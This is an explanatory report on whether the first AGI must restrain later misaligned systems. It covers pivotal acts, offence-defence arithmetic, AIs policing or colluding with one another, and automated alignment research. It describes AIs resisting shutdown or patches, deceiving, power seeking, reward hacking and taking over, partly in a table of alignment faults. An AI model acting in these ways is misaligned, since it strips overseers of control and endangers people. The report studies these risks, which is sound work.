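# Whether the first capable AI must be aligned enough to stop later ones, and how the offence-defence balance bears on it

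## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled humans. Much of the writing on AI risk asks whether the first such system will be safe. A separate question concerns the systems that follow it. Suppose one laboratory builds a safe AGI, meaning one that does what its developers ask and harms nobody. A year later, five other laboratories, some less careful, can each build their own. The first laboratory's success does not by itself make the other five systems safe. Unless all five turn out to be safe, something has to stop the unsafe ones, and the obvious candidate is the first AGI, which has a year's head start.

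A "safe" AGI can mean one that causes no catastrophe itself, or one that also protects the world from AGIs that other people build. People disagree about whether the first AGI has to meet the second, more demanding standard. Much of the disagreement is about the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort a defender needs to defeat an attack that took a given amount of effort.

### Alignment, corrigibility and takeover

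Discussions of "alignment" usually start from a definition by the researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition, called intent alignment, covers the AI's motive but not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but he is still aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stereotypical example of misalignment, a system that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

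Christiano's list of the mistakes an aligned assistant can make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which bears directly on the five laboratories. An aligned first AGI therefore does not guarantee that its own successors will be aligned, let alone systems that others design.

Intent alignment is also narrower than sharing a person's values. On the Alignment Forum, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* asks for a name for the broader kind, which covers all of a person's goals. It gives the example of an employer who wants her parents to be well looked after but does not intend her employee to do it. In the case of defence, an AGI that pursued all its developers' goals might move against a reckless rival laboratory unasked, because its developers would like to survive. An intent-aligned AGI would do so only if it believed they wanted it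 to. It would also serve a malicious operator as faithfully as a kind one, so a later system can be dangerous through misuse as well as through its own aims.

A corrigible system accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Corrigibility matters most when alignment is imperfect, because it lets people fix their mistakes. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a digest of an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, contrasts it with a more ambitious design, an AI that acts on its own authority to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer). Yudkowsky expects neither design to work. He thinks human values are too complex for programmers to encode correctly at the first attempt, and that a system with goals has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then reach them.

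In this report, catastrophic misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, in a way that would kill or permanently disempower humanity if nothing stopped it. A system can therefore be catastrophically misaligned even if a defender stops it. An AI takeover occurs when one or more AI systems take control of the world from humans.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one actor to dominate all others. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dominating others may take much more power than destroying them, since the dominant actor may also have to be secure against future attacks. This puts the first AGI, the defender in the example, at a disadvantage. It might need something close to dominance if it had to prevent every dangerous system for good, while a dangerous AGI from the fifth laboratory would not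 need that much power to ruin the world.

### From Good's docile machine to the founding of OpenAI

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good explained how machines could advance so far. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell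 us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo pointed out that popular quotations often drop that proviso.

The proviso concerns a single machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, so the character of the first matters a great deal, and his account leaves little room for several laboratories working from their own plans. He had, however, considered rival machines three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if the first two appeared in America and Russia, they would confer by satellite and decide to connect themselves into one machine, which he offered as a possible route to world government. Two machines that merged in this way would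 no longer keep each other in check.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the single-power outcome a general name, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first AI to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would put it in a position to form a singleton. In the case of the five laboratories, an early AGI with that much power could stop every later system if it were safe, but nobody would be left to stop it if it were not.

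Readers disputed how likely such an advantage was. Katja Grace (2014) presented Bostrom's chapter to an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. One participant suggested that the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 might have been enough for world domination if the United States had used it without restraint. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the things that keep humans from exploiting such an advantage do not apply to artificial systems. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. In the reading group, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if they surprised most of the world, but without such changes he saw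 little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The rival idea, that AI systems might police one another, was also circulating by then. A participant in Grace's reading group had transcribed a 2007 talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who thought that humans would probably be too slow to monitor AIs "but AIs could monitor AIs". He imagined a large population of intelligent agents and humans under a shared constitution, each with an interest in stopping anyone who broke the law.

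On 11 December 2015 this became something like the policy of a new research organisation. OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world. The announcement's wording has changed slightly since. The copy posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) refers to AI being "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. The version now on OpenAI's site ends the phrase at "as possible", without "safely".

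The co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether open AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that humanity keeps its bad members in check because most people are good and act collectively. He expected a large number of AIs to restrain the few people who meant harm, and thought this much more probable than a single AI becoming vastly more powerful than everything else. If there were only one such AI, and it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

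The blogger Scott Alexander, who quoted the interview at length, replied six days after the announcement in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He objected first to the idea that anybody would be "using" a superintelligence. If Google Maps sends drivers off a cliff, he argued, Google can patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not accept the patch and might act to prevent it. Altman's answer had dealt mainly with bad people who have obedient AIs, and Alexander thought nobody could count on AIs being obedient.

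His other objection was about speed. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who does no testing. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. If Dr. Good publishes his methods while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the system on. In a "hard takeoff", where an AI goes from the level of a cow to proving famous open conjectures within a month, there would be no period when many comparable AIs could restrain one another.

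Alexander conceded that OpenAI's model made most sense if progress was slow and control easy, because the world would then probably have many roughly equal AIs that people could adjust until they cooperated. So he and Altman disagreed less about what would happen in a given kind of world than about which kind to plan for. This is hard to see from Alexander's opening parable, in which well-meaning elites send every household instructions for making a nuclear weapon from car parts, and a builder's mistake destroys a hemisphere. Defence is impossible in the parable, since a neighbour with his own weapon couldn't help, but whether AGI resembles such a weapon is the point in dispute.

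Some supporters of openness held their position. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied directly to Alexander and argued for strong public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted more of the worry. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good. In a passage highlighted by O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he warned that openness about source code and science might make the race closer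 and make it more likely that the winner would be unable to implement safety measures.

### A good AI will stop a bad one, or one bad AI is enough

Altman told Levy that there will be bad AIs but good AIs will stop them, which is the informal version of the case for optimism. The argument has real force because societies survive even though many people wish others harm. They survive partly because individuals have roughly similar strength and no lone criminal can kill everyone. The comparison weakens if a single AGI can do irreversible damage before anyone responds, or if the "good" systems share the flaw that made the bad one bad. The good AIs also need the means to act and someone's permission to use those means.

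The opposite intuition is that one bad AI is enough to cause disaster, because extinction allows no second attempt and defenders must therefore stop every attack. This also depends on an unstated assumption that a dangerous AGI could still do irreversible harm while equally capable systems were watching for it. If an attack needed far more resources than the defence against it, a long series of dangerous systems might be built without any of them causing disaster.

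The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to compare the two intuitions. Suppose each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, and humanity can have either one superintelligence, which will probably be misaligned, or a large population of them, about a tenth of which will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, because humanity is then almost certain to have some powerful advocates and might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They accept that prolonged conflict among the systems could make humanity a civilian casualty.

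Their preference holds only if an aligned tenth can protect people from the other nine tenths. In a population of a hundred, about ninety systems would be misaligned, and if any one of them could destroy humanity on its own, the single roll of the dice would be a much better bet. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive as long as a "critical mass" of the systems are aligned. The size of that mass depends on how hard it is to defend against an AGI, which the thought experiment doesn't specify.

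For the laboratory with the first AGI, then, the answer depends on four quantities:

- **How many later systems there are.** The example has five, but the number could be far larger if designs leak or somebody publishes them.
- **How often a later system is dangerous**, whether because of its own aims or because of the people directing it.
- **How reliably defenders stop a dangerous system** before it does harm that nobody can undo.
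- **How safe the defender is.** An AGI able to shut down five rival projects could do a great deal of damage if its own alignment failed.

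## The argument that every later system must be safe or be stopped

The best-known case for making an early AGI responsible for all the later ones is in items 4 to 7 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. He describes the list as "individual rants", so it has no formal structure, but the four items amount to an argument with these premises:

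1. Within about two years of one actor gaining the ability to destroy the world with AI, five others will have it, and weaker actors will follow them.
2. Unless something prevents it, at least one of these actors will build a catastrophically misaligned AGI.
3. The leading actor can't prevent this by holding back, or by building only a weak and harmless system.
4. People have no way of stopping all the later builders without AGI, and an AGI too weak to be dangerous would not give them one.

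Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must use an early, dangerously powerful AGI to stop later ones, in what he calls a pivotal act. That AGI must be aligned well enough not to cause the catastrophe itself.

Premise 1 depends on the wide availability of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and on researchers continuing to improve and publish algorithms. Together, these keep reducing the share of the world's computing power needed to build AGI. Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at two years or five actors. He thinks that if every powerful actor refrained from building AGI, the deadline would only move back, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

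He illustrates premise 3 with a sponge. A sponge is perfectly safe, but a laboratory that builds one has not stopped a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. His stock example of such a rival is Facebook AI Research.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Yudkowsky argues that the other builders do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as the people who would try to stop them. Anything that overcame them would therefore need abilities that people lack, and a system with such abilities would not be harmless. If a weak system were enough, he argues, people could do the job today. But an AI might far exceed people at one useful task, such as finding flaws in software, without being able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky replies in item 8 that abilities do not separate so neatly, just as any method that learns to drive red cars will also drive blue ones. This analogy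 does not show how far an AI's defensive skills could exceed its dangerous ones.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers's request for explicit premises, gives more support to premise 2. It argues that an AGI able to reason about the hard sciences about as well as people can would have goals, and that killing humans would help with most goals that place no value on human survival. The least informed and least careful builders would therefore produce dangerous systems by default. The essay also makes the "much stronger claim" that the most careful builders will fail too. Premise 2 does not need that claim because, according to the essay, someone will sooner or later run a powerful AGI without the safety measures even if careful developers succeed.

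The claim that every later system must be safe or be stopped is almost a tautology, because a catastrophically misaligned system by definition causes disaster if nothing stops it. Critics can still dispute how hard the condition is to meet and who has to meet it.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that developers build N systems after the first. Each is catastrophically misaligned with probability m, and defenders stop a misaligned one with probability s. A system causes a catastrophe only if it is misaligned and nobody stops it, which has probability m(1 − s). If the outcome for one system has no bearing on the next, the chance that humanity survives all of them is

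(1 − m(1 − s))^N

Nobody has measured m or s for AGI, so every input here and below is illustrative. If there are a hundred later systems, each with a ten per cent chance of being misaligned, and defenders stop nine out of ten misaligned systems, then each system has a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Humanity's chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37 per cent. To raise this to 90 per cent, the defenders would have to stop about 98.9 per cent of misaligned systems, letting through one in 95 instead of one in ten.

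The number of dangerous systems that defenders should expect to miss, N × m × (1 − s), gives a quick estimate of the chance of survival. When the risk from each system is small, that chance is about 37 per cent if the number is 1 and about 90 per cent if it is 0.1. A treaty that halves the number of systems therefore improves the chance about as much as a training method that halves the share that are misaligned, or a defender that misses half as many. An obedient AGI controlled by somebody who wants to kill people would also count towards m, since defenders would have to stop it too.

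The answer depends heavily on N. With only five rival laboratories and the same ten per cent risk of misalignment, humanity would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving with no defence, and a 95 per cent chance if defenders stopped nine in ten misaligned systems. With a thousand later systems, defenders would need to stop about 99.9 per cent of the misaligned ones to give humanity a 90 per cent chance. Premise 1 therefore matters for more than the timing, because a defence that is good enough against a handful of large companies would almost certainly fail once small groups could build AGI.

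However, it isn't obvious what counts as one system. A million copies of a model have the same trained parameters, so they count as one draw when estimating the chance of misalignment, but defenders might have to stop many of them separately.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reason in much the same way about human oversight of AI. They argue that over thousands of years, small risks accumulate across many systems unless the risks are perfectly correlated. They doubt that oversight can be reliable enough to survive this, because nearly every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a supervisor who can miss a warning or an off switch that can fail. Their long horizon requires very high reliability. A less reliable defence might be enough over a decade or two, with fewer systems.

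### When each system is safer than the last

The calculation is pessimistic because it treats the hundredth system as no safer than the first. In the main example, about ten of the hundred systems are misaligned and defenders catch nine of them. Each of those nine failures is evidence about what went wrong. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people can learn from any failure short of an existential one, including an AI's failed takeover attempt.

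Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent for the first system, after defenders have done what they can, and falls by a fifth with each later system, to 4 per cent, then 3.2 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving an endless series of such systems is then about 78 per cent. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent, the chance of survival would be 0.6 per cent after a hundred systems and would keep falling towards zero. Most of the danger in the declining series comes early. The chance of surviving the first five systems is 84 per cent, and the chance of surviving the first ten is 80 per cent.

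The result is possible because the individual risks add up to a finite total, here 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, which makes the chance of survival close to e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent. If the risks declined more slowly, for example from 5 per cent to a half of that, then a third, a quarter and so on, their sum would grow without limit. The chance of survival would be about 77 per cent after a hundred systems and 49 per cent after a million, and would approach zero as more were built, even though each system was safer than the one before.

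Cappelen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the risk would keep falling. First, better AI helps people make AI safer, but it also brings new abilities that existing safety methods may not cover, so the balance between danger and safety should fluctuate. Second, developers who have a safe system tend to use the safety margin to build a more powerful one. If a new capability returned the risk to 5 per cent after every twentieth system, the chance of surviving a hundred systems would drop from about 78 per cent to about 29 per cent.

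The falling series requires someone to act on the lessons of failure, and *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives a reason they might not. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from experiments, and he thinks Yudkowsky understates this. But he also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late.

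### If all later systems are misaligned, or none

So far we have assumed that each system has its own separate chance of being misaligned, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do in their thought experiment about a large population of AGIs, a tenth of which are aligned.

A person who gives alignment a ten per cent chance may instead be uncertain about a single fact, whether the usual training methods work. If they do, all the systems will be aligned, and otherwise none will be. On this reading, there is never a population in which only a tenth of the systems are aligned. A hundred AGIs have the same ten per cent chance of being aligned as one AGI, so the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer the hundred.

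The difference is just as large when misalignment is the less likely outcome. The table again uses a hundred later systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of misalignment. In one column the risks are independent, and in the other there is a 10 per cent chance that all hundred systems are misaligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is.

| Share of misaligned systems that defenders stop | Survival if risks are separate | Survival if misalignment is shared |
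|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

With shared misalignment, there is a nine in ten chance that no later system is dangerous, so humanity survives at least that often. In the remaining case, the defenders have to stop all hundred dangerous systems, so defence makes little difference until it is nearly perfect. Even the small benefit in the table is probably an overestimate. If every later system is misaligned because the usual methods don't work, a defending AI trained by those methods is likely to be misaligned too.

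Neither column is realistic. Developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in a standard technique could affect every system, but they also differ in how careful they are. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the standard methods fail for everyone, and that otherwise each system has a separate risk of about 5.3 per cent, which keeps the average risk at 10 per cent. If defenders stop 90 per cent of unsafe systems, humanity has about a 56 per cent chance of surviving.

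These figures make it hard to interpret an estimate such as "AGI has a ten per cent chance of being misaligned" on its own. If the risk is mostly shared by all builders, the main question is whether alignment methods work. If it depends mostly on the individual builder, a careless hundredth laboratory remains a serious problem even after the first ninety-nine have succeeded.

### Whether the first AGI has to do the stopping

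Even if capability spreads and some later builders would produce dangerous systems, the first AGI does not necessarily have to stop them. The later builders might adopt alignment methods that work, people and states might stop them from building such systems, or several AGIs of similar strength might restrain a dangerous one.

If builders adopt working methods, m falls. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could help by doing alignment research and giving convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also use up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He considers the search for a single pivotal act misguided, because many smaller contributions could greatly reduce the danger even if none is decisive. The formula supports this, since cutting m from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent raises the chance of survival from 37 to 90 per cent even if defenders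 do not improve.

But a published method reduces the danger only from builders who use it. Imagine that ninety-nine of the hundred later builders adopt a perfect method, and the last one ignores it and has an even chance of building a misaligned system. If nobody can stop that system, humanity's chance of survival is 50 per cent. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that the leaders of some large actors openly disdained talk of AGI safety. Builders would adopt a method without persuasion if it also made AI more useful, but they would have a reason not to use it if it made AI slower or more expensive.

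Action by states reduces N. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to defect was smaller. But he thinks the policy is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances implies.

Cappelen and colleagues describe the obstacles in more detail: the world does not agree that AI is an existential threat, governments and companies have strong reasons to want it, and each party gains from continuing while everyone bears the risk. But they also point out that the special chips used for large models are scarce and very hard to manufacture, so governments might monitor them or restrict their sale. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the hardware is everywhere, at least while building AGI takes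 a great many of the best chips. If better algorithms make it possible to build AGI on ordinary hardware, his claim becomes much stronger.

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible ways for a ban to come about, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. This conflicts with defence, which prevents the accidents that might lead to a ban. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI built in 2030 from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, no government intervenes, and a decade later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In the formula, a higher s for the early systems leads to a larger N, because stopping those systems removes the warning that might have led to a ban. The paper suggests putting more effort into using accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, though it does not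 conclude that people should let accidents happen. On that view, a defender that stopped a dangerous system would do well to make public what the system had tried to do.

A temporary halt would also help. In the calculations above, the risk from each system can fall if people have time to learn. A ten-year halt that let researchers find better methods could therefore turn a series of systems with constant risk into one with declining risk, without any AGI acting as a guard. Yudkowsky rejects delay as a solution because it only postpones the deadline, and he is right that delay by itself does not change the final result.

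In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak defends the third possibility, that other AGIs of similar strength do the stopping. He accepts that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if there were no others. But he thinks no absolute level of intelligence makes one misaligned system fatal, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but which is poor and isolated today. He argues that as long as aligned systems have far more resources than unaligned ones, they should keep order roughly as police forces and armies do now.

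On this view, no individual AGI has to be the protector. The seventh could be misaligned as long as most of the others were not, and even the first could be if it had no chance to act before its rivals arrived. But the example of North Korea doesn't show how large an advantage the aligned systems would need. Other countries contain North Korea partly by threatening its leaders, who want to stay alive. An AGI with copies hidden around the world might not respond to threats the same way.

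Carlsmith points out a risk in relying on AIs to restrain one another. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over the world, and that this is possible if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving. But as AIs become stronger, people may be able to restrain one only by using others. Stopping a superintelligent hacker, for instance, might require a superintelligent defender. The AIs that do the restraining could then hold enough power between them to take over if they cooperated. Safety would depend on a whole group of AIs never joining forces, instead of on one AGI being trustworthy as in the original argument.

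Carlsmith mentions some ways to depend on them less. AI tools with no goals of their own, technology whose behaviour humans can verify, and humans themselves could each do part of the work.

### Whether there will be a clear first AGI

Barak doubts that the arrival of the first AGI will be an event that everyone could date. Current systems perform at the level of a graduate student in some areas and a middle-school pupil in others, and industries adopt them at very different speeds. He expects this unevenness to continue while several developers in several countries advance together. People may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions.

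This is a problem for any plan in which a laboratory builds an AGI, pauses, uses it to make the world safe, and only then allows wide deployment. Barak criticises a plan to have an expert AI scientist solve alignment before anyone deploys AGI, because he thinks there will be no gap in which to do it. By the time AI can do safety research better than people, he expects it to be in use throughout society, including in places where it could do great harm. He would therefore have developers devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety at all times, instead of saving the work for a special period. The same objection applies to a guardian AGI. If one company leads in cybersecurity, another in biology and a third in robotics, none of them has "the first AGI" or a clear head start in everything that defence requires.

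*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* uses a definition to avoid part of the difficulty. It dates the invention of AGI to the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year, and counts any system built in the following five years as early. The argument therefore covers a period instead of a single machine. But nobody can tell at the time that the period has begun, because several developers may believe they are a year away and only hindsight will show which of them was right.

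Yudkowsky would probably reply that his argument doesn't depend on there being a clear first AGI. His *AGI Ruin* defines the first critical try by what a system can do, for example whether it is smart enough to design a dangerous nanosystem and pay someone to assemble the ingredients. Even if progress is smooth, some system will be the first to have such an ability, possibly without anyone noticing. Carlsmith, who defines the critical try by the ability to take over the world, agrees that people may not know when it is happening, and adds that more critical tries may follow. A blurred boundary might make matters worse, since a developer could cross it while believing that its system was still harmless.

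This reply preserves the idea of a threshold, but smooth progress also changes the world in which a system crosses it. Christiano thinks it very unlikely that the first AI able to overpower humanity with nanotechnology would arrive in a world otherwise like today's. He expects that slightly weaker AIs would already have either killed people in some less exotic way or enormously advanced human research. If he is right, the system that crosses the threshold will face defences that earlier systems helped to build.

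Gradual progress guarantees only that the predecessors exist. They help only if they can strengthen the world's defences before they, or systems like them, can destroy the world. If an AI can design a pathogen a year before any AI can design a reliable defence against one, it makes no difference that both abilities developed gradually.

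## How an early AI could hold back later ones, and who may let it

Suppose that the first laboratory's AGI does what its developers intended, and that they want to use its year's head start to protect the world from the five laboratories behind them. They could use the AGI to:

1. perform a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world;
2. help the later builders align their own systems;
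3. take up the resources and opportunities that a rogue AI would need in order to grow;
4. detect dangerous systems and shut them down;
5. help states agree on limits and enforce them.

A pivotal act needs no one's agreement, but it requires a very powerful AGI. A modest AGI might be enough if states set the limits, which takes a great deal of agreement.

### The pivotal act and its critics

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". An AGI would build tiny machines to find and destroy the chips around the world, so that nobody could train a rival. In *AGI Ruin* he says he doesn't want anyone to do this. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and thinks it would be needlessly hard to align machines that have to find chips in a complicated environment. He believes that every pivotal act anyone has thought of is politically unacceptable,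 so he picked one that he could disown.

Nobody has the authority to permit such an act, since it would destroy property in every country, including chips that belong to governments and armies. The laboratory would have to go ahead without permission and be strong enough to survive the response.

Yudkowsky thinks that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning one that a harmless AI could perform. He points out that people have looked for one without success. He also argues that the safe way to teach an AI a skill is to let it fail millions of times where failure does little harm. But nobody can rehearse destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice the first failure. To do the job, the AI would therefore have to apply its skills far beyond its training, and its good behaviour would have to carry over equally far.

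In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects developers to use early systems for large projects more safely by training them on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combining those skills in collaborations that at first include many humans. Yudkowsky judges each proposal by whether it would stop Facebook AI Research by itself. If Christiano is right that no single act need be pivotal, this is the wrong test, because several measures could succeed together even if none would be enough alone.

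In the earlier case, a hundred later systems each have a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives humanity a 37 per cent chance of survival. A measure that halved the risk from each system would raise this to 61 per cent. Four such measures would raise it to 94 per cent if their effects multiplied, even though no single one is pivotal. Yudkowsky could reply that the effects would not multiply, because a system far more capable than the defenders would get past all four.

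Christiano's political objection does not depend on such figures. In many of the proposed acts, a laboratory gains overwhelming military power and then uses it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how forcefully governments would respond. He also thinks that preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how politics will go.

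Some of those governments have nuclear weapons. To act against one safely, the laboratory would have to stop it from retaliating, including with missiles from its submarines. The security researcher Sam Winter-Levy told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that American missile submarines are extremely hard to find, partly because a search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Tyre suggests in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that machine learning could eventually locate them. Unless the AGI could find a nuclear-armed state's submarines within its year's head start, that state could respond to a pivotal act by threatening retaliation that the laboratory couldn't prevent.

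Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that even planning a pivotal act does harm. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's GPUs, its rivals will fear that the laboratory may destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to build an AGI first. The laboratory must also employ people willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them will steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company for the greater good.

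Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that no actor should try to change the world's course alone, because doing so is too dangerous. He thinks several states and companies should each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters while different governments install them in their own territory.

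Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. These are fair questions, since sharing out the work would still leave a need for force against those who won't take part. But Critch's process has the advantage that states can introduce it in stages, and each can see what the others are doing before it goes further.

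### Helping later builders align their systems

The first laboratory could instead have its AGI do alignment research and give the results to the other five. The AGI would have to be a good researcher, but it would not need weapons or access to anyone else's computers. The laboratory could publish the results without asking permission, and the other five would decide whether to use them.

Christiano expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He takes Yudkowsky to be arguing that humans could not verify the results, and replies that in virtually every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Alignment may be one of the fields where checking is harder, because a method could pass every test people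 know how to run and still fail once a system was capable enough to benefit from deceiving them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well current AI does this work. They asked agents running on Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, to find training methods that correct ten known faults in other models:

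| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request if the user disguises it cleverly |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
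| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success without doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then posted the result to a forum where other agents could build on it. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor, itself a Claude model, read the code before each run and rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model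 or used test data. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 40 to 70 out of 100 would score 50%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing very well on one test and neglecting another.

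According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had not used in their search. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to propose their own methods. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

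The contest favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The humans had one attempt each and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent on average. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent.

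An early AGI would eventually have to help align systems stronger than itself. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the Opus model's score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for a process that needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. The 65 and 72 per cent scores came from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri had served as an independent check in the main experiments, but here Sonnet had been working to raise the same kind of score.

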